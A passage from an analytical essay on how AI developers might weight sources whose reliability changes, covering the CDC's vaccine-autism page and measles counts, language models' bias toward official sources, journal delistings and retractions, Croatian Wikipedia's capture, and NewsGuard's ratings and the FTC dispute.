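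The "Right" label is also a problem because it describes the government that the CDC answers to, and a count of flu cases has no political slant. Adding left-leaning sources, the usual remedy for a slant, would not correct a false statement about vaccines. The label would presumably also have to change with the next Democratic president, even if the same staff kept publishing the same tables. The factual score is more useful, but it applies to the whole site, including older material, much of which the entry describes as sound.

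The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) offers an alternative to the CDC on one subject, vaccines. Its vaccine schedule has differed from the CDC's since 2025, so a retrieval tool can show a parent both. The AAP isn't neutral, because its members give vaccines for a living, but it publishes its reasons and others can check them.

### The measles count

Jetelina's advice assumes that the agency's data are safer from political interference than its recommendations. This is reasonable, because politicians have little reason to object to counts of wastewater samples. But a dispute over measles showed that interference can affect the data too.

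On 25 August 2026 Pennsylvania notified the CDC of two measles-related deaths, the state's first in 35 years. NOTUS's *CDC Scrubs Two Pennsylvania Measles Deaths From Its Website* reports that both appeared in the national count until the CDC removed them, a few days after Kennedy suggested that the state had misclassified or even fabricated them. A Pennsylvania official told Reuters reporters Abutaleb and Levine that CDC staff had already accepted the deaths when Kennedy asked for them to be removed. Three unnamed sources told the reporters that Schwartz, whose independence Cassidy had vouched for, carried out the request without objecting.

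The definition of a measles death is open to question. Pennsylvania counts a death as "measles-associated" if there is laboratory or epidemiological evidence of measles, even if the coroner does not consider measles the immediate cause, according to PBS. Kennedy said that a county coroner had rejected the state's finding about one of the infants, WDEZ reported. The CDC announced that it was re-evaluating how it classifies measles deaths, to make reporting more consistent between states, but did not explain why this had become necessary.

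Either definition could be defensible, but the change is suspicious because the agency reconsidered the existing rule only after the staff had applied it and the health secretary had disliked the result. The change also means that someone who asked a chatbot how many people had died of measles in the United States that year could have been told two, based on Pennsylvania's records, or none, based on the CDC's.

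None of this casts doubt on the flu data. A developer would do better to downgrade the CDC only on subjects where political appointees have overruled its staff, and to add subjects when that happens again. Downgrading only its vaccine advice would leave out the measles count, while downgrading everything it publishes would include the wastewater figures.

### How models treat official sources

Language models appear to treat government sources as reliable by default. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The people, places and products were fictional, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers made 7,440 such pairs and attributed the tables to invented sources of four kinds: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and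 social media users.

For each pair, they measured how likely the model was to choose answer A without any sources, and again when one table came from source x and the other from source y. The preference for x is the difference:

preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gave answer A a 50% chance at first and a 60% chance once A was attributed to a civil registry and B to a social media user, its preference for the registry would be 10 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

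Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether named or on social media. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to both kinds of individual. The models' rankings were similar, with an average agreement of 0.74, where 1 means identical. When the models were also allowed to say that the question couldn't be answered, most still chose a side in most cases, and the ranking hardly changed.

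A small amount of repetition could overturn the models' preference for the government source. When tables from two different social media users contradicted one from a government agency, all 13 models switched to the users' answer. The same happened when a single user's table appeared twice. But when the researchers listed both users above one table, the models stayed with the government's answer, which suggests that repeating the text mattered much more than adding a second source.

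These habits are unhelpful in the CDC's case. A retrieval tool that fetched the rewritten page along with newspaper reports and a statement from the AAP would initially give the page more weight. If several websites had copied the CDC's text, the copies could add to that weight. Repetition could also support the correct answer, since many medical organisations publish similar statements that vaccines don't cause autism. But anyone can make copies, and a model that gets the right answer because it saw more of them has not weighed the evidence.

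On autism, the danger is probably limited. The experiment's fictional facts were equally plausible, whereas a real model is trained on years of text about vaccine studies, including the CDC's old page, so one contrary document may well not change its answer. The experiment is more like the case of the measles count. A model's training data can't include how many people died in Pennsylvania last month, so the model has to rely on what it retrieves. A "government first" rule doesn't settle which source to use, because the state's health department and the CDC are both government bodies.

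Schuster and colleagues also trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to resist repetition. In conflicts between a government source and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78%, from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1. This would protect a model against people who flood the web with copies of a lie. But it could also make the model rely more on a government source that has become unreliable, especially since the trained model also gave less weight to agreement between two users. The researchers warn that institutions "can be captured and lobbied", and they don't recommend any fixed ranking of sources.

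The 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters, so the newest commercial systems may behave differently. Evidence on what commercial chatbots cite is more limited. *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, by Washington and Yilma, describes a test in which Yilma asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot about 11 false health claims on three occasions between November 2023 and August 2024. At first ChatGPT named agencies such as the CDC only for questions about COVID-19 or vaccines, but by 2024 it named them on a wider range of health topics. Gemini moved in the opposite direction, towards general links. The test had only one user and the models are now obsolete, but it shows that what chatbots cite can change within months without any change at the agency.

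The CDC's ranking as a source has to depend on the question, as with the ADL's hate-symbols database. A chatbot should still cite the CDC when a parent asks which vaccines the government recommends. The agency's page is the best source for that, just as the Daily Mail is a good source for its own opinions. But if the parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the CDC's page on the subject is only one document among many, and a bad one.

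### A test for any administration

If one developer downgraded the CDC because Kennedy opposes vaccines, another could downgrade it because a later secretary supports them. To keep politics out, the test should depend only on how a change came about and who else accepts it, and it should give the same result if the political parties' roles are reversed.

A health agency ought to change its advice when the evidence changes, so the developer should ask whether there was new evidence. Because political leaders can always find some study to cite, the developer should also check whether the agency's own specialists reviewed the change in the normal way. Specialists can be wrong or afraid for their jobs, so the developer should also check whether independent bodies abroad agree. Those bodies have access to much the same research and don't answer to the same politicians.

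The November 2025 rewrite fails on all three counts. HHS cited no new evidence of a link, and staff scientists did not review the text. Anders Hviid, who heads epidemiology research at Denmark's Statens Serum Institut and worked on the Danish studies, called it "a reversal of the burden of proof". In December 2025 the World Health Organization's committee on vaccine safety examined the research again and found no causal link.

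The test also has to work on a Democratic administration. In September 2021, under President Joe Biden, CDC director Rochelle Walensky recommended COVID-19 boosters for people whose jobs exposed them to the virus, although the agency's vaccine committee had voted nine to six against it. She did so openly and after a full review, and the Food and Drug Administration had authorised those boosters.

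| Change | New evidence? | Normal review? | Independent agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosters for exposed workers, September 2021 | Yes, though experts disagreed about what it showed | Yes, but the director overruled the committee | Partly: Britain offered them to health workers but not to all exposed workers |
| Autism page, November 2025 | No | No | No |
| Autism page, July 2026 | None reported | No, HHS made the edit during talks over a nomination | Not with the claim that remained |
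| Measles deaths, 2026 | A coroner's reported doubt about one of the two | No, staff had already accepted both | No, the state health department had classified both as measles-related |

The answers on the booster decision are mixed, which would justify a closer look but not a downgrade. The measles case shows that abroad is sometimes the wrong place to look, since no foreign agency has Pennsylvania's medical records. The other body needs its own access to the evidence and its own chain of command. Pennsylvania's health department qualifies, but it answers to a Democratic governor who was publicly quarrelling with Kennedy, so its word alone would not be enough either.

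A single "no" shouldn't trigger a downgrade. In April 2020, during Trump's first term, the CDC began advising the public to wear masks, after evidence that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19. The World Health Organization did not give similar advice until June. A developer who judged the CDC only by whether health authorities outside the US agreed with it would have downgraded it for giving this advice before they did.

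Some hypothetical numbers show how much more the answers tell a developer together. Suppose 5% of an agency's changes are political impositions. Of the sound changes, 10% lack new evidence, 10% skip normal review and 20% lack agreement abroad. Of the imposed ones, 80%, 80% and 70% do. If the answers are independent of one another, the chance that a change was imposed is

| Answers | Chance that the change was imposed |
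|---|---|
| Only normal review is missing | 3% |
| New evidence and normal review are missing | 56% |
| All three are missing | 92% |

The answers are not fully independent. In an epidemic, an agency may act on thin evidence and shorten its review for the same good reason, so two missing answers would mean less than the table implies. The developer should review such cases by hand and automatically downgrade only for changes that fail on every count.

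For the autism page, that means giving low weight to new text on vaccines and autism from 19 November 2025 onwards, and full weight to earlier copies. The downgrade should also be reversible. HHS has promised to update the page with the results of its own research. If it published that research with the data, and the CDC's scientists and health bodies in other countries accepted the findings, the developer should raise the page's weight again, even if the findings were unwelcome.

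## Scientific journals: downgrading by published criteria

Some organisations that rate scientific journals publish their criteria, so a journal can know the standard before anyone questions its work. The best known is Web of Science, Clarivate's database of journals and citations. Its editors accept fewer than 15% of the journals they assess and can remove a journal after accepting it.

### How Web of Science removes a journal

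Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* lists 24 criteria for quality and four for influence, which Clarivate judges mainly by citations. The quality criteria include whether articles fit the journal's stated scope and show signs of adequate peer review, in which other experts check a paper before publication. A journal that loses influence moves to a less selective part of the database, but one that fails on quality is removed. High citation counts therefore can't make up for poor checking, whereas popularity can in a ranking of websites based on links.

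A review can start with a reader's complaint or with Clarivate's own monitoring. Clarivate uses an AI tool to find journals with unusual features and decide which to examine first. According to its *Supporting integrity of the scholarly record* (2023), the tool, then new, had flagged more than 500 journals at the start of that year. By 20 March, Clarivate had removed more than 50 of them and was still investigating others. If it had removed every flagged journal automatically, about nine in ten removals would still have been unconfirmed by then.

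While Clarivate reviews a journal, it stops adding the journal's new articles and posts an "On Hold" notice, which it describes as neutral and not a presumption of misconduct. Under Clarivate's *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process*, Clarivate adds the missing articles if the journal passes. If the journal fails, they stay out, but older articles normally remain in the database except in the most serious cases. Removal is therefore usually a forward-looking downgrade, like CNET's. A developer could copy the hold by leaving a journal's new articles out of a training run until the review ends.

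A journal that is removed loses its impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles. Many researchers use that number to decide where to publish. The journal must also wait at least two years before applying again. The publisher can appeal, but only by showing that the journal met the criteria when the editors judged it, so fixes made after the decision don't count.

Clarivate may shorten the wait, or keep a journal in the database, if the publisher reports a problem early or responds promptly to a review. The publisher must also stop more bad papers getting in, investigate the suspect ones and retract (formally withdraw) those that need it. Clarivate says it doesn't penalise journals for retractions. Such penalties would give publishers a reason to leave bad papers alone.

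The criteria are public, but Clarivate keeps the details of each review confidential, even from the readers who complained. Outsiders can't check whether Clarivate treated two similar journals alike, whereas they can read every argument in a Wikipedia discussion.

### Hindawi: the journal first, then the papers

Wiley, an American publisher, bought Hindawi for $298 million in January 2021. Hindawi's journals were open access (free to read) and published many special issues, which are collections of articles on one theme, often run by guest editors. Paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers and sell authorship of them, used the special issues to publish their work. Wiley stopped publishing special issues for three months, which cost it $9 million in revenue.

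On 20 March 2023 Clarivate removed 19 Hindawi journals from Web of Science. Clarivate announced "more than 50" removals in total, but Times Higher Education's *Nineteen Hindawi journals delisted by Clarivate’s Web of Science* (2023) reports that a comparison of the lists showed 82 removals. Clarivate's figure covered only journals that its AI tool had flagged, which may explain the difference. Journalology's *Delisted* notes that the 19 journals, out of Hindawi's 268, published half of Hindawi's content.

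Jay Flynn, an executive vice-president at Wiley, said the company had found misconduct in peer review, "purged bad actors", introduced new checks and sped up retractions. Wiley was soon retracting papers on a scale no publisher had seen before.

| Period | Hindawi papers retracted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January to mid-December 2023 | Over 8,000 | Retraction Watch |
| Two years to May 2024 | Over 11,300 | ISSN |
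| Total by December 2024 | Over 13,000 | deevybee |

The first figure comes from Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023), which also reports that all publishers combined had never retracted so many papers in a year. The second comes from ISSN's *Wiley shuts 19 scholarly journals amid AI paper mill problems* (2024). The third comes from *Finland vs. Germany* (2024), a blog post by the psychologist Dorothy Bishop (deevybee). It is just under 5% of the 267,000 papers Hindawi had published. Wiley expected to lose $35–40 million in revenue in the financial year that included most of 2023.

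Most of these retractions came after Clarivate had removed the journals, so for months the removal was the best warning readers had about thousands of papers that still looked sound.

Wiley said it would stop using the Hindawi name in 2024, and in May of that year it closed 19 journals, a different group from the earlier 19. CAMD's *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover* reports that Clarivate had removed 11 of them, and that Wiley called the closures normal business practice. A developer who had given "Hindawi" a low weight could miss the surviving journals, which now appear under Wiley's name. It is safer to record each journal's ISSN, the standard number that identifies a periodical, and to note any new ISSN when a title changes.

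### Finland downgrades by publisher

Finland's Publication Forum rates journals for the country's universities, and about 300 researchers sit on its panels. In 2024, level 1 was the basic standard, levels 2 and 3 were for leading journals, and level 0 was for journals that had not qualified. The ratings affect how much government money each university gets, and articles in level 0 journals count for less.

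The panels struggled with journals that met the published criteria but didn't seem to check papers carefully. Many belonged to MDPI and Frontiers, two large open-access publishers that charge authors per article. Publication Forum's *Grey area journals to level 0* describes a "grey area" of journals that try to publish as much as possible with the least editorial work. The panels had already moved 60 journals to level 0 in spring 2024, judging each one separately, but they suspected some faults came from how publishers ran all their journals.

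On 30 September the steering group changed the rule to let panels count a publisher's operating model against a journal. Panels could make an exception if they could recommend publishing there "without reservation". Publication Forum's *Changes to the classification* (2024) reports that the group then moved 271 journals to level 0 from the beginning of 2025. By Bishop's count, 187 were from MDPI and 82 from Frontiers. The panels kept 16 other MDPI journals and 22 other Frontiers journals at level 1. These were about 8% of the MDPI journals moved or kept and 21% of the Frontiers ones, so the panels did not treat the two publishers identically.

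Bishop supported the decision. MDPI reported a median of 17 days from receiving a paper to a first decision, which she considers too fast for careful review, since an editor may have to ask 20 people to find two or three reviewers. She also describes a paper that a reviewer had recommended rejecting. It was then submitted to a second MDPI journal, where it also received negative reviews, and a third published it. If MDPI counts each submission separately, it can report rejecting two of the three, even though it published the paper.

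In its *Statement on JUFO's Reclassification of MDPI Journals* (2025; JUFO is the Finnish abbreviation for Publication Forum), MDPI argued that downgrading so many journals at once could not have involved a fair assessment of each. It also pointed out that publishers with subscription journals charge authors fees too, and asked why those publishers did not face the same standard. Frontiers objected that all its downgraded journals met the level 1 criteria when assessed individually, and that it had received no substantial feedback on any particular journal.

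The complaint about fees is only partly fair, because Publication Forum was concerned about fees combined with hasty checking. The complaint about procedure is stronger. Publication Forum found that the journals met its published criteria, but downgraded the journals on a new ground it had adopted ten weeks earlier. It wrote the missing criterion afterwards. Publication Forum's *Panel meeting (3) 20.11.2025* (2025) records a new requirement of "thoroughness", meaning careful and reliable editing and peer review. The panels now apply it with the help of a checklist of 19 problematic practices, the Federation of Finnish Learned Societies' *Publication Forum (JUFO) Checklist of Problematic Editorial and Quality Assessment Practices* (2025).

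Publication Forum's *A checklist helps identify problematic editorial and peer-review practices in scientific publications* (2026) says the panels reported seeing more of the same practices at publishers they considered high-quality when they commented on a draft of the checklist. This supports MDPI's demand for a common standard but doesn't show that MDPI's journals meet it.

### Revisions to the Finnish ratings

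Researchers can propose that a journal return to level 1 if they give reasons other than its impact factor. Publication Forum's *Results of Spring 2025 panel evaluations* (2025) lists the first journals restored, about six months after the downgrade. They include Frontiers in Psychology and four other journals with Frontiers in their titles, and MDPI's Animals, Agronomy and Behavioral Sciences. The same panels downgraded Heliyon, from the much older publisher Elsevier, starting in 2026.

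Two more of the restored journals, the International Journal of Public Health and Public Health Reviews, belong to the Swiss School of Public Health. The school hires Frontiers for publishing services but has its own editors. A rule based on a publisher's operating model is poorly suited to such journals, because the publisher doesn't decide which articles to accept.

Whether a journal regains its rating also depends on someone in Finland taking an interest in it. A sound journal in a field with few Finnish researchers may stay at the lowest level because nobody has proposed upgrading it. A developer elsewhere therefore shouldn't take its low rating as a sign that the panels have reviewed it again.

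In September 2025 the steering group decided to rename "level 0" to "other identified publication channels". People associated level 0 with poor quality or fraud, but it also included properly reviewed journals that were new, local or partly written for the public. A developer who treated the whole level as unreliable would also have misjudged those journals.

Publication Forum applies upgrades immediately but delays downgrades until the following January to give researchers time to adjust. The delay is fair to researchers who have already submitted a paper to the journal. An AI developer doesn't owe anyone this notice, and waiting would only expose more users to papers the panel already doubts.

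### Where fixed criteria help and where they fail

Published criteria let an honest editor prepare for a review and a publisher argue that a particular finding is wrong, but they also show a dishonest publisher what to imitate. A publisher can easily list experts and describe peer review on its website, but getting those experts to read the papers is much harder. Bishop cites research that found MDPI reviews with repeated phrases, apparently from a template, and reviewers who admitted they knew little about the subject. The papers would still have passed a simple check that each had two reviews.

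Checking a sample of papers and their reviews is therefore better than checking a journal's policies. The criteria could stay public, but keeping the sample secret until after the check would make it harder for journals to prepare.

Raters also rely on one another's decisions. Publication Forum's *Paneelikokous (21) 9.4.2026* (2026) records that in April 2026 one Finnish panel considered eight journals in language and related fields and lowered all eight. Each had lost its place in either Scopus, a database that competes with Web of Science, or the Directory of Open Access Journals. Scopus dropped one of them, the American Journal of Semiotics, in 2018, nine years before the Finnish downgrade will take effect. That journal and one other still told readers that Scopus covered them.

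For some of the eight journals, removal from the directory was the only ground recorded in the minutes. A developer who treated the directory's decision and the Finnish one as separate findings would count the same evidence twice. MDPI's defence has a similar weakness, because it cites the 298 of its journals in Web of Science and the 389 in the open-access directory, and the two lists have overlapping criteria.

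### Why papers need their own corrections

A journal's rating doesn't show which of its papers are bad. Excluding everything Hindawi published would have removed about 254,000 other papers along with the 13,000 retracted ones. Many of those others are presumably sound, though nobody has investigated them all.

A hypothetical journal has 1,000 papers, of which 300 are fake. Investigators have found and retracted 200 of the fakes. In the table, a paper at half weight counts as half a paper.

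| Treatment | Sound papers | Fake papers | Share that is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Halve the journal's weight | 350 | 150 | 30% |
| Remove retracted papers | 700 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Do both | 350 | 50 | 12.5% |

Halving the journal's weight reduces its influence but leaves the proportion of fake papers unchanged. Removing the retracted papers lowers that proportion, but the 100 undetected fakes remain. The lower weight limits their influence, and a developer can raise it again as the investigation nears its end.

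The number of retractions is a poor guide to a publisher's quality. Bishop found 582 MDPI retractions since 2010 among 1.4 million articles, or 0.04%. Hindawi's rate is more than a hundred times higher, largely because its owner, Wiley, searched for fake papers.

### Retracted papers in language models

Language models often fail to connect a paper with its retraction. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and had either been retracted or raised other serious concerns. The model assessed the quality of each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

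They then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered yes, or leaned that way, about two thirds of the time. These answers are harder to interpret, because a claim can be true even if its paper was retracted. The missing warnings are more informative, since the papers were prominent enough that the model's training text probably included some discussion of their faults.

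Literature search tools can make the same mistake. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes a study by Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and colleagues. They asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

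The magazine asked four research tools questions based on the same 21 papers. Elicit cited 5 of the retracted papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added better retraction data to its search engine, and in a repeat test that August it cited only 5. Twenty-one papers from one field are a small sample, and these systems have since changed. But the drop from 18 to 5 suggests how much a retrieval tool can improve when its operator updates the index.

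Crossref, a nonprofit that registers identifiers for scholarly articles, acquired the Retraction Watch Database in 2023 and made it free for anyone to use. The database held more than 45,000 retractions at the time (Retraction Watch, 2023). An operator can match the database's identifiers against its own index every day and mark the retracted papers. The database can lag, however, because staff review every entry by hand. At the end of 2023, they had not yet entered all of that year's retractions.

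Marking a retracted paper is usually better than deleting it, because the tool can then find both the paper and the retraction notice when someone asks what happened to a famous study. The tool should not rely on the paper when someone asks whether a drug works. Copies on preprint servers and authors' own pages may have a different identifier and no notice, so the operator has to look for those too.

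A retraction does not change a model that has already finished training. The developer can supply the notice through retrieval, but the model can still repeat the retracted claim if it answers without searching. Removing the paper from the corpus helps only the next model, and even that model may learn the claim from news stories and later papers that repeated it. The developer could instead put the retraction notice at the top of every copy of the paper, so that the next model trains on the claim and its retraction together.

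## Croatian Wikipedia and NewsGuard: when the raters are captured or pressured

A developer who uses other people's ratings also has to ask whether the raters still deserve trust. Capture means that a faction, owner or government controls a rating process and uses it for its own ends. A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia in this way for about nine years. NewsGuard, an American company that scores news sites, still controls its own ratings, but the US government has restricted who may use them.

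### How a few administrators took over an encyclopedia

In 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month to Croatian Wikipedia. In a community that small, ten people voting together can win most votes, including elections of administrators. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's finding that one group had de facto control of the site from 2011 to 2020. The group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Their articles repeated Croatian far-right narratives, such as by playing down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia during the Second World War.

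Wikipedia's rules on sources did not prevent this, because somebody has to decide how to apply them. An administrator could remove a correction, dismiss its source as unreliable and block the editor who put it back. Each step would look like ordinary enforcement to an outsider. Blocks also helped the group keep power, since blocked editors can't vote in later disputes or elections. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) summarises academic research reporting that the group also ran a network of fake accounts.

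Critics raised the problem in 2013 on Meta-Wiki, where editors from all Wikimedia projects discuss shared business. That year, Croatia's education minister advised pupils not to use Croatian Wikipedia. The group kept control for another seven years. Each edition of Wikipedia largely governs itself, so in practice complaints about the administrators had to be handled by those same administrators.

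The group lost control of Croatian Wikipedia in 2020, after other editors renewed the complaint. Over the next few months, volunteers with access to account records exposed fake accounts, and leading administrators lost their powers. The Foundation did not publish its assessment, written by an anonymous outside expert, until June 2021. The expert described deep-rooted bias and disinformation and called the case "project capture".

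The expert partly blamed the existence of separate Wikipedias for Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian, whose speakers can understand about 90% of one another's text. For an editor who lost an argument on the Croatian edition, moving to the Serbo-Croatian one was easier than staying to fight, and such moves probably left the Croatian edition more uniform. The assessment also criticised the wider system, describing the evident failure of the discussions on Meta-Wiki as "a problem for public and regulatory confidence in the self-governance model", in a passage reprinted in The Signpost.

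A developer can compare Croatian articles with those in the three neighbouring editions, and somebody should check the sources if, for example, the Croatian account of a wartime camp is very different. The right weight also depends on when the developer downloaded the text. A copy from 2015 deserves a low weight on modern history and politics, but nothing suggests that the group interfered with articles on chemistry. A copy from 2022 was made after the group lost control, but it still contains any of the group's sentences that nobody had rewritten. The weight on history should therefore rise as samples of articles improve, not all at once when the administrators left.

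### The Serbian bans of 2026

On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned at least six editors of Serbian Wikipedia, including three administrators, from all its projects. Serbian Wikipedia has 713,000 articles and only 11 active administrators. That is about 65,000 articles per administrator, compared with about 17,000 on English Wikipedia. Two Serbian magazines had reported nationalist revisionism in Serbian Wikipedia's articles on the Yugoslav wars and pro-government wording in its coverage of recent anti-corruption protests.

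The Foundation gave no public reasons, which is usual for its bans. Its policy describes bans as a last resort that follows a complaint, an investigation and the approval of several staff members. Bluerasberry and colleagues think the reports of bias probably influenced the decision, but point out that a ban alone does not establish wrongdoing.

Most outside coverage described the six as an ultranationalist group. An experienced Serbian editor told The Signpost anonymously that they had no apparent connection and did not seem to act together. Some supported the government, some opposed it, and others had mostly edited non-political articles. Editors on the Serbian edition began drafting an open letter to the Foundation. But another anonymous user told the magazine Vreme that the bans were "a huge success for freedom of knowledge and opinion".

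Secrecy may protect the people who complained, but nobody outside the Foundation can tell whether the bans broke up a faction or removed six unrelated editors. A developer shouldn't raise or lower Serbian Wikipedia's weight because of them. Checking a sample of its articles on the wars and the protests is better, since the articles and their full editing histories are still public.

### How NewsGuard scores a site

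NewsGuard employs journalists to answer nine yes-or-no questions about each site. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) describes the criteria as apolitical and weighted by importance.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Regularly corrects errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
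| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

If a site fails any criterion, the journalists give its editors a chance to respond, and senior staff then check the rating. A score of 60 or more counts as reliable, according to *MurkySky* (2025), which used the ratings to study the social network Bluesky.

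The total score can hide which criteria a site fails. A site that fails the two heaviest criteria and passes the rest scores exactly 60, so NewsGuard would rate it reliable even though it repeatedly publishes false content and gathers information carelessly. In practice, such a site would probably also fail on corrections or headlines. A site that passes the five credibility criteria but discloses nothing about its owners, advertising, managers or writers scores 75. A developer who cares about accuracy should therefore ask for the results on all nine criteria as well as the total.

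NewsGuard earns money from subscribers and from companies that license its data. Advertisers use its ratings to avoid appearing on unreliable sites, and since February 2023 NewsGuard has offered the same data to AI companies. It also runs a news chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 sources its journalists consider generally reliable, and it shares the revenue with the publishers the chatbot cites. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that NewsGuard expanded the chatbot to France, Italy, Germany, Austria and the UK in September 2026.

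The chatbot creates a conflict of interest. NewsGuard pays the publishers, so they can't simply buy a good score, but a publisher that falls below the threshold now loses that income and has another reason to fight the rating. NewsGuard also loses material that its chatbot needs. The risk is greatest for a large newspaper in gradual decline, since the chatbot may cite it every day.

### Stable scores

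*Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) examined NewsGuard's database across countries and found its ratings stable over time. Other researchers rely on this finding. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), for example, scored the links in tweets with a single copy of the database from September 2024.

As with Common Crawl's site rankings, stability across the whole database doesn't show how quickly a score falls when a newsroom gets worse. To find out, one would have to take sites that got worse at a known time, such as CNET after its sale, and count the months until their scores fell.

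NewsGuard's reliable-or-unreliable label is less stable than the score behind it. Co-author Jana Lasser says in Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* that the label is "prone to changes in the database over time", and recommends using the full score. Suppose a heavily shared site slips from 62 to 57.5, crossing the cutoff of 60. Every link to the site now counts as unreliable, and a study of misinformation could report a sudden surge. A training pipeline that dropped everything below 60 would likewise lose the whole site over a 4.5-point change.

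### The conservative case against NewsGuard

Conservative critics say that NewsGuard's criteria are neutral on paper but it applies them more harshly to the right. In *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, an analysis on the Media Research Center's site, Vazquez (2023) found that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average.

The comparison with foreign state media has drawn more attention. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that NewsGuard scores China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as high as Newsmax. It also notes that NewsGuard co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax". Other news organisations later authenticated material from the laptop.

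NewsGuard executive Matt Skibinski accused Sibarium of cherry-picking. He told the Free Beacon that Fox News and the New York Post score well above China Daily, and that Newsmax did worse because its site had so much false or egregiously misleading content. Even if he is right, the comparison could still expose a weakness in the criteria. None of the nine criteria covers government control over what a newspaper may report, or what the newspaper leaves out, and a censored paper can still get credit for correcting its misprints and naming its owner.

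As with Wikipedia's list, a gap between left and right does not by itself prove bias. According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, the study by Lühring and colleagues found no bias against conservative outlets. Breaking the gap down by criterion would help settle the question. The four disclosure criteria are worth 25 points together, as much as the whole gap, and anyone can check whether a site names its owner. The charge of bias would be weak if most of the gap came from these criteria. If it came from the 22 points for false content, someone would have to compare the stories NewsGuard counted against each side.

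### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 20 May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand's 31 requests went back to 2018 and covered NewsGuard's methods, ratings, finances, customers and communications.

An advertiser may choose on its own to avoid a news site, but competing advertisers may not agree to boycott one. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had used shared lists of "unsafe" publishers to coordinate such boycotts. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson argued that NewsGuard had not been singled out, since the investigation had seventeen demands outstanding, some of them to groups that did different work. He added that NewsGuard could not name any article that had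 provoked the demand, and that it had not changed its reporting in response to the demand.

NewsGuard's evidence of retaliation consists mostly of statements Ferguson made before the investigation. In November 2024 he wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", and in December that it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The first remark concerns competition law, but the second concerns the content of the ratings, and a boycott would be just as illegal if the ratings behind it were fair.

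NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages and says its legal costs exceeded 28% of what it had earned from the advertising services under investigation. Ferguson replied that every such demand costs money. In January 2026, FTC staff dropped most of the requests and narrowed others.

The restrictions on NewsGuard's customers may matter more. In June 2025 the FTC let Omnicom, a large advertising company, buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that it not make agreements with others to steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax and other conservative organisations told the FTC that this wording might not be enough. In September the FTC expanded the definition of a viewpoint to cover judgments about whether news reports are true and whether a publisher follows journalistic standards.

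Ferguson defends the condition by arguing that a merger between two big agencies makes a boycott easier to organise. This is a reasonable concern, because an agency that applies one list to all its clients can cut off a publisher even if no client chose to. But the FTC could have required each client to make its own choice without defining a judgment about accuracy as a political viewpoint. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) gives the critics' version of events in its title. Newsmax asked for stronger wording and got it, but this doesn't prove that the FTC acted to help Newsmax.

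NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026, represented by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. In its complaint, quoted by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), NewsGuard accuses the agency of "brazenly using its power not for any issue concerning trade or commerce". In April, three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, accepted nearly the same terms as Omnicom. They may still use such ratings when an advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC then withdrew its demand for documents, saying it no longer needed them. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made matters worse by closing off more of its market.

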